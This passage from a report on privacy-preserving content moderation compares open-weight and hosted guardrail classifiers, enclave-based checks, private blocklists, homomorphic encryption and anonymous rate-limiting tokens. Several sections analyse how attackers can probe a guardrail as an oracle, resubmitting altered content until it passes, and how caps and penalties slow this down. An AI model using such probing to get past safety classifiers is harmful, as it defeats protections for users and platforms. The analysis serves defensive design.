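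OpenAI publishes guardrail models but uses a private model, Safety Reasoner, in its own system. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) compares the two published models with Safety Reasoner. On a hard internal test that required judging each text correctly under several policies at once, Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% and the published models scored 46.3% and 43.6%. OpenAI also uses smaller private classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner checks. An attacker who practiced on a published model would therefore learn something about OpenAI's approach, but could not be confident that the same attack would work on its servers.

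### What publication gains

Running the guardrail locally protects privacy because a person who asks a local chatbot about an illness or a violent partner does not have to send the question to anyone for a safety check. A company could provide the same privacy with a guardrail whose weights it tried to hide, but users would have to trust the company about what the guardrail looks for.

Privacy also depends on the rest of the application. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) argues that processing on the device is not enough to ensure privacy for AI built into operating systems. Apple's 2026 framework, for example, lets an app start a conversation with the model on the phone and continue it with a larger one on a server, which also receives the earlier conversation. A local guardrail does not keep that conversation private.

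Publishing a guardrail's weights also lets outsiders find errors. Harsh and colleagues and Young could run the guardrails without asking the developers for permission or sharing their test prompts. Their work showed that one reading of "controversial" moved a model from first place to tenth. Developers choosing a guardrail need to know this, as do users whose harmless questions it might block. But even with the weights, outsiders may be unable to tell what a particular application prohibits unless its policy and threshold are also public.

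The third benefit is that filters can be adapted to their setting. Mistral notes that content suitable for a cybersecurity tool may be harmful on a mental-health platform. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) recall that in 1996 residents of Scunthorpe, England, could not sign up for the internet service AOL because its profanity filter blocked a four-letter string in the town's name. Anyone who holds the weights can correct such errors without the original developer's help. Changing a written policy is often enough, though OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

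These benefits make it easy to justify publishing the weights of guardrails for devices whose owners want them. A hosted service gains less from publication, because it can adapt and audit its own guardrail without publishing the weights and its servers already receive users' prompts.

### Hosted classifiers with private weights

A hosted classifier must receive text in readable form to check it. A company that runs both the chatbot and the classifier already receives each request and answer, and usually knows which account they belong to. The classifier therefore adds little exposure, although a flag may lead an employee to read the conversation. Someone running a local chatbot would lose most of its privacy by using a hosted classifier, because every message would go to a server to be checked. Processing the messages in an enclave could reduce this exposure.

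In return, the company can enforce its rules against accounts as well as individual messages. If several requests look harmless separately but worrying together, the company can warn the user, limit how often the account can send requests, or close the account. A local guardrail that sends no reports can only refuse the next request, and the user can then try again.

A company that hosts a guardrail can also learn from what people send. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial guardrail that its operators update as new threats appear and test on real traffic. This means using customers' conversations to improve the guardrail. The developer of a guardrail that runs on a user's laptop gets no such examples unless users choose to send them.

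Servers can also run more thorough checks, though these take considerable computing power. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI had used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning in some launches. To avoid delays, the company sometimes runs Safety Reasoner while the user is receiving an answer, and steps in if it finds a problem.

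A company can keep a classifier's weights private and still publish its error rates. In November, OpenAI (2026) released a model card for a hosted classifier that detects new CSAM. The card covers laboratory tests, performance in use and differences between demographic groups. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), organisations must apply to use the classifier and must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST is a nonprofit that provides free safety tools, including one that connects to this classifier.

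Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcome the model card because platforms had depended on a few classifiers whose makers disclosed very little. Publishing a model card instead of the weights avoids the risk that the weights would leak abuse images. Outsiders must still rely on OpenAI's own measurements, but approved organisations can compare those with the errors they find when they review flagged images. This review will identify false alarms, but not images the classifier missed.

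## Designs that hide both the content and the filter

A hosted guardrail processes everything users send on the company's servers, while a local one gives users access to its weights. Some designs try to hide both the content from the company and the filter from the user. They use either hardware that blocks access even by whoever controls the machine, or cryptography that lets two parties compare data without revealing it to each other.

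### Checking content in a server enclave

WhatsApp can summarise a user's unread messages with a language model that is too large for a phone. Because of end-to-end encryption, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, needed a way to process the messages on its servers without being able to read them. It runs the model in an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a server. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company updated in October 2026, describes the steps:

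1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential. This proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp, but not whose copy it is.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. The relay hides the phone's IP address from Meta, and encryption hides the request from the relay.
3. Meta's system chooses an enclave without knowing who is asking.
4. The enclave sends the phone short codes calculated from the software it is running. An AMD chip in the server signs them with a key unique to that chip.
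5. The phone checks the signature, and checks that the codes appear in a log that a third company, Cloudflare, maintains. If either check fails, the phone sends no messages.
6. The phone encrypts the messages with a key that only it and the enclave hold. The enclave returns an encrypted summary and keeps no copy.

*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), a review of the system by the security company NCC Group for Meta, describes a second language model called the Output Guard. It runs in its own enclave and checks whether each summary complies with Meta's standards before the user gets it. The model's weights are never sent to the user, and Meta never receives the messages. Meta says its staff cannot infer a classifier's verdict from the amount of data travelling to and from it.

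Meta is extending the system from summaries to whole conversations. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026) reports that in May Meta announced a chatbot mode that runs in the same enclaves. To get current information, the chatbot can send Meta up to five search queries of 100 characters each, in readable form but without the user's identity. Users can see these queries and turn off web search.

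#### Whom the user must trust

Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users of this system must still trust Meta to guard its signing keys, not to hide malicious behaviour in the parts that are not open source, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly. Users must also trust the chip makers, because Meta's threat model excludes attacks that would need their help.

The review took 115 person-days and found 21 problems. One of the most serious was that Meta supplied the keys that phones used to encrypt their requests for the relay. Meta could have undermined particular users' anonymity by giving them different keys. Fastly now distributes the keys. Meta fixed 16 of the problems, accepted the risk of four, and left one minor one open.

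Meta-approved researchers can inspect the programs that run in the enclaves, but not the models or their instructions. The log contains only a short code for each model, which changes if anyone alters the model. A user can therefore confirm that the guard model is the one Meta logged, but cannot tell what it looks for. The root hash in Apple's 2021 plan had the same limitation.

#### Limits of the hardware

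In their 2023 survey, *SoK*, Scheffler and Mayer warn that trusted hardware is vulnerable to many known side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from a computer's physical or timing behaviour. Many of these attacks can extract entire encryption keys.

AMD says its enclaves do not protect against some side-channel attacks. Meta acknowledges that the NVIDIA graphics processors it uses do not encrypt their own memory or the connections between them. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered physical attacks improbable because they require access to the building, special tools and a lot of skill. But they noted that both vendors' protections are fairly new and have "imperfect track records".

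Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a similar system, announced in 2024, that is designed to limit what an attacker who breaks into a server can read. The phone encrypts each request so that only a few of Apple's servers can read it, and the software that proposes those servers receives no information that identifies the user. An attacker who controlled one server could read a small share of the requests but could not target a particular user. Apple also takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, to detect tampering.

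In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which use Intel and NVIDIA chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software wherever a compromised component could leak user data, so the system does not rely on the chip makers' enclaves alone. NCC Group assessed Google's own system in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025).

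#### What it costs

Meta's paper gives no figures for delay or price, but the summarising model and the Output Guard each need their own machine and large graphics processor. For simpler checks, enclaves can be extremely fast because they run ordinary software on unencrypted data. Scheffler and Mayer list a malware lookup in trusted hardware that searched 67 million entries in a quarter of a millisecond.

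### Protected hardware on the phone

Phones have protected hardware too. An iPhone's Secure Enclave holds encryption keys that the rest of the phone cannot read. A phone maker could use such an area to hide a filter from the phone's owner:

1. The maker would send out the weights in encrypted form.
2. The phone would check that its software was genuine before letting the protected area decrypt them.
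3. An app would pass a picture in, and the protected area would return only a verdict.

The picture would never leave the phone, so the user would not have to trust a server, but they would still have to trust the maker's description of what the filter was built to detect.

The maker, in turn, would depend on the hardware to resist attacks by the person holding it. This is harder for a phone than for a server enclave in a guarded building, because anyone can buy a phone, open it and work on it for months. Scheffler and Mayer's warning about side channels applies to trusted hardware in general, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the software that runs inside phones' protected areas.

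Memory is another constraint, because phone makers usually reserve only a small part of a phone's memory for protected software, and Meta's compressed guardrail for phones takes up 440 megabytes. A developer could protect just part of a model, but the phone's owner could then study the rest. In *Privacy-preserving Moderation of Illegal Online Content*, a 2025 report for the Alan Turing Institute, Stockwell, Wake and colleagues add that the need for special hardware makes such systems difficult to introduce across many kinds of device.

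Even with perfect hardware, the owner could still submit pictures to the filter offline and see the results. The protected area could limit the number of checks, as phones limit wrong passcode guesses. But a filter that covers the whole screen may have to check hundreds of pictures a day, so a limit low enough to hinder an attacker would interrupt normal use.

### A private blocklist

Cryptography can hide both a list and the content checked against it without special hardware. *Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter, 2026) describes such a system for detecting malicious programs attached to emails. The security company wants to keep its blocklist secret, and the sender does not want to show the company a private program. Malware authors often change their programs slightly, so the system also has to recognise near-copies.

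Suppose Ann wants to email a program to Ben. The check works as follows:

1. Ann's computer and the company's server jointly calculate a fingerprint of the program. They use a garbled circuit, a method for computing a result from inputs that the parties keep secret from each other. It takes the fingerprint from the program itself, so Ann cannot submit the fingerprint of a harmless file instead.
2. A second protocol compares the fingerprint with every entry on the blocklist. If it is too close to one of them, the check stops.
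3. Otherwise, the server stores a token for the program on a list of approved items. The token does not reveal the program, and Ann cannot reuse it for a different one.
4. Ann sends the program to Ben. Before opening it, Ben's computer works with the server to recalculate the token and confirm that it is still on the approved list.

Ben's check is necessary because Ann could swap the program after her own check, or the company could discover in the meantime that the program is malicious. The server keeps tokens only until the blocklist changes.

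Ann does not have to trust the company with a program that passes. But if a program is too close to a blocked entry, the server learns the program's fingerprint, so a false positive reveals something about an innocent program. In Scheffler and Mayer's terms, this is partial client privacy. Neither Ann nor Ben can check what the company has put on the list.

#### Seconds for a short list, minutes for a long one

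Ann's check is slow, and the time grows with the length of the list. These are the times for a 10-kilobyte program:

| Entries on the blocklist | Time for the sender's check |
|---|---|
| 100 | 19 seconds |
| 500 | 50 seconds |
| 1,000 | 88 seconds |
| 5,000 | 6.6 minutes |
| 10,000 | 13 minutes |

Larger files also take longer. With 100 entries, a 100-kilobyte file took almost two minutes and a one-megabyte file took about 17 minutes. The researchers based their file sizes on email attachments from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Most programs are much larger now, so the longer times are probably more realistic.

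For a five-kilobyte program, the check also had to transfer about 60 megabytes of data just to calculate the fingerprint. The 12-core test server could handle about 250 simultaneous checks against 100 entries, but only about 20 against 10,000.

A short list can cover a lot of malware, because each entry can represent a cluster of similar programs. Zhang and colleagues grouped about 16 million samples this way. Wider clusters make the list shorter and the check faster, but they are also more likely to include a harmless program. For information about accuracy, the researchers refer readers to earlier work on the fingerprint functions.

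Ben's check of a 100-kilobyte file took 0.19 seconds and about 7 kilobytes of data, however long the blocklist was. Repeating a private comparison with the list would have taken about 160 seconds and 34 megabytes. If 1,000 people received the file, their checks would take about three minutes in total, compared with about 44 hours for 1,000 full comparisons. The design therefore suits a program that one company sends to many customers much better than a photograph that one person sends to another.

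#### Faster lookups and what they rely on

Other private lookups are much faster, but they solve easier problems or require more trust. The first three rows come from Scheffler and Mayer's survey.

| Design | Entries | Time | What it relies on or reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware lookup in trusted hardware | 67 million | 0.25 milliseconds | The hardware must resist attack |
| Exact lookup of web addresses | 3 million | 10 milliseconds | Two servers must not collude |
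| Matching of image fingerprints | 16.7 million | 10.5 seconds | The server learns about matches |
| Half-Moon Cookie, sender's check | 10,000 | 13 minutes | The server learns the fingerprint of a match |

These times are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different machines and methods, but the differences are too large for faster computers alone to explain. Looking for an exact entry is like looking up a word in a dictionary, while Half-Moon Cookie has to measure the distance to every entry.

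Stockwell and colleagues consider private set intersection, the method in Apple's 2021 plan, particularly promising. They recommend that encrypted services test it as a way to check content before upload. Stockwell's co-author Dan Sexton is chief technology officer of the IWF, which campaigns for such checks.

### Computing a score on encrypted content

Finding new material requires a classifier, and homomorphic encryption allows one to run on data that stays encrypted. Suppose a very simple classifier represents a message as two numbers, multiplies them by its weights, 3 and 5, and adds the results. If the message's numbers are 2 and 4, the phone encrypts them and sends them to the server. The server multiplies and adds the encrypted numbers without decrypting them, then returns an encrypted result. The phone decrypts this and gets 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26 without ever receiving the weights.

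Encryption protects the message, so the user does not have to trust an enclave or its manufacturer. But the service becomes harder to question. Stockwell and colleagues warn that neither the provider nor the user may be able to tell why the system flagged something.

The other drawback is speed. They report that such calculations can be thousands of times slower than ordinary ones, and that most practical systems can do only basic matching. At a thousand times slower, a 10-millisecond check would take 10 seconds. Other cryptographic methods for running classifiers privately also require a lot of time and data transfer. One web-page checking system in Scheffler and Mayer's survey took 3.6 seconds and exchanged 1.3 gigabytes of data in its largest test.

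The small example is also insecure, because anyone who can choose the two numbers and see the exact score can work out both weights with school algebra. A real classifier is far more complicated, but the system should still compare the score with the threshold before decrypting anything. That comparison is much harder to do on encrypted numbers than addition or multiplication.

### User reports and metadata

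A service can avoid much of this burden by relying on people to report what they receive. User reporting was a main method of detection in a third of the designs that Scheffler and Mayer reviewed, not counting those for monitoring network traffic. The service does not have to scan anyone's messages, so an attacker has no automatic filter to extract or test.

The company needs to know that a reported message is genuine. Message franking, which Facebook Messenger uses, attaches cryptographic evidence to each message. If the recipient reports a message, the company can verify that the sender sent it, while unreported messages stay private. The evidence adds little overhead, and one design in the survey needed 489 bytes and about 7 milliseconds per message.

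Reporting works best when the recipient objects to the message, as with harassment or scams. Two offenders exchanging abuse images will not report each other. Stockwell and colleagues add that a report comes only after the harm has begun, and that an abused child may be unable to make one.

Services can also analyse metadata, such as how many messages an account sends or what its files are called. Scheffler and Mayer found metadata analysis in 14% of the same group of designs, mostly for detecting spam or for finding abuse material by its file names. In one test, a classifier was correct about 94% of the file names it flagged. Offenders can defeat file-name detection by renaming their files, though it may still catch those who don't.

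Metadata analysis also conflicts with the anonymous enclave systems. Apple and Meta designed theirs to conceal who sends each request, but finding suspicious accounts requires linking requests from the same account.

### Why hiding the weights is not enough

Stockwell and colleagues write that homomorphic encryption adds "a fundamental mathematical barrier to evasion" because attackers can no longer study the detection rules. This is true of attackers who would have inspected the weights, but an attacker can still submit a picture, see that the filter blocks it, change it and try again.

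A system meets Scheffler and Mayer's definition of server privacy if a dishonest user learns nothing except the filter's responses to whatever content they choose to submit. Even a system that fully meets this definition is still an oracle if it blocks or warns, because the user sees its decision.

Half-Moon Cookie also lets a sender find out whether a program passes. The fingerprint function is public, so a malware author can already measure in private how much an edit changes a program's fingerprint. The protocol hides only the positions of the blocked clusters, and each check reveals a little about them.

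Half-Moon Cookie takes 19 seconds per query, so the 1,000 queries that NIST found to be enough for many recent attacks would take just over five hours. The delay is therefore only a weak defence against attackers, though it inconveniences honest senders.

A company running an ordinary server can watch for repeated probing, as Google can when scammers test their pages in Chrome. By design, WhatsApp's enclaves give Meta much less information, which protects attackers as much as anyone else. Meta does not know who sent a request and cannot read it or see a classifier's verdict. The software also processes each request independently and keeps nothing afterwards, so Meta cannot tell when the same person is testing the filter repeatedly and recording every refusal.

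### Limiting queries without identifying users

Anonymous tokens can restore one of the server's defences, a cap on the number of queries. A service gives each account a fixed number of tokens and requires one for every check. To prevent the service from recognising a token later, the phone can use a blind signature:

1. The phone chooses a random number and disguises it.
2. The service confirms that the account has not reached its limit, then signs the disguised number.
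3. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number the service has never seen.
4. When the phone later asks for a check, it sends the number and signature without identifying the account. The service verifies the signature and confirms that nobody has already used that number.

The service's records show who received tokens and how many, but not who spent a particular one. Apple uses such single-use credentials for Private Cloud Compute. Meta's credentials allow a limited number of uses, partly to control the load on its servers. In *Anonymous credentials*, the cryptographer Matthew Green calls Privacy Pass the most widely deployed standard for such tokens and says that Cloudflare, Apple and Google use versions of it.

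Websites without accounts need help to enforce a limit. According to *Rate-Limited Tokens* (2024), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, the basic protocol cannot link a person's repeated requests for tokens. The draft's earlier 2022 version proposes dividing the work between an attester and an issuer. The attester knows the user, but the phone encrypts the website's name so that the attester cannot read it. The issuer holds a secret key for each website. Together they produce a code that stays the same whenever that user requests tokens for that website. The attester can then count the requests without knowing which website they are for, and it resets the count after a fixed period.

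#### An example with 50 tokens a day

Suppose a messaging service gives each account 50 tokens a day and uses one to check each picture. Someone who sends 20 pictures a day will never notice the limit. An attacker who needs Q answers and has A accounts, each with L tokens a day, will need about

Q / (A × L) days

With one account, collecting 1,000 answers takes 20 days. If the same model ran on the attacker's phone and took 10 milliseconds per picture, collecting them would take 10 seconds.

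With 20 accounts, the attacker needs one day. Cutting the limit to 10 tokens would raise this to five days, but the honest user would run out halfway through their 20 pictures. The service would then have to block the remaining pictures or let them through unchecked. If it let them through, an attacker could use up their tokens and then send anything.

The cap is therefore only as strong as the controls on opening accounts. Requiring a phone number or identity document makes each extra account more expensive, but it also gives the service more information about its users, even if it cannot link users to their checks. People can also pool or sell their tokens, because the service cannot tell who is spending them.

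#### Repeated probing and bans

A cap limits how often someone can probe the filter, but it does not reveal that they are probing, because 50 slightly different versions of one picture use as many tokens as 50 holiday photos. The service also cannot cancel a particular attacker's tokens after issuing them, because the tokens are untraceable.

Cloudflare writes that anonymous credentials can let a website block a specific malicious user without identifying them, though the standard is still at an early stage. But the malicious requests have to be identified first. If the enclave identifies them and reports the result to the company, it reveals something about private content. If it does not report the result, the company has to trust an automatic rule that it cannot check against individual cases. A banned user may also open another account, a problem that Stockwell and colleagues raise about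 anonymous blocking in general.

One compromise would be to deduct more credits for a blocked picture than for one that passes. Some proposed credentials carry a balance, and the service returns a new credential with a lower balance after each use. Suppose a user gets 50 credits a day, and the enclave deducts one for a picture that passes and ten for one that it blocks. If half of an attacker's tests were blocked, each test would use 5.5 credits on average, so 1,000 tests from one account would take 110 days, instead of 20 days at one credit per test. An honest user who sent 20 pictures in a day and had one wrongly blocked would use 29 of the 50 credits.

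WhatsApp's system does not work this way, and the idea has drawbacks. The enclave would have to hide the new balance from the company, because a sudden drop would reveal that it had blocked something. An honest user who had four of 20 pictures wrongly blocked would run out of credits before the end of the day. Charging for refusals is therefore fair only if the filter makes few mistakes, and the company would struggle to find out how many it makes because it cannot see the verdicts.
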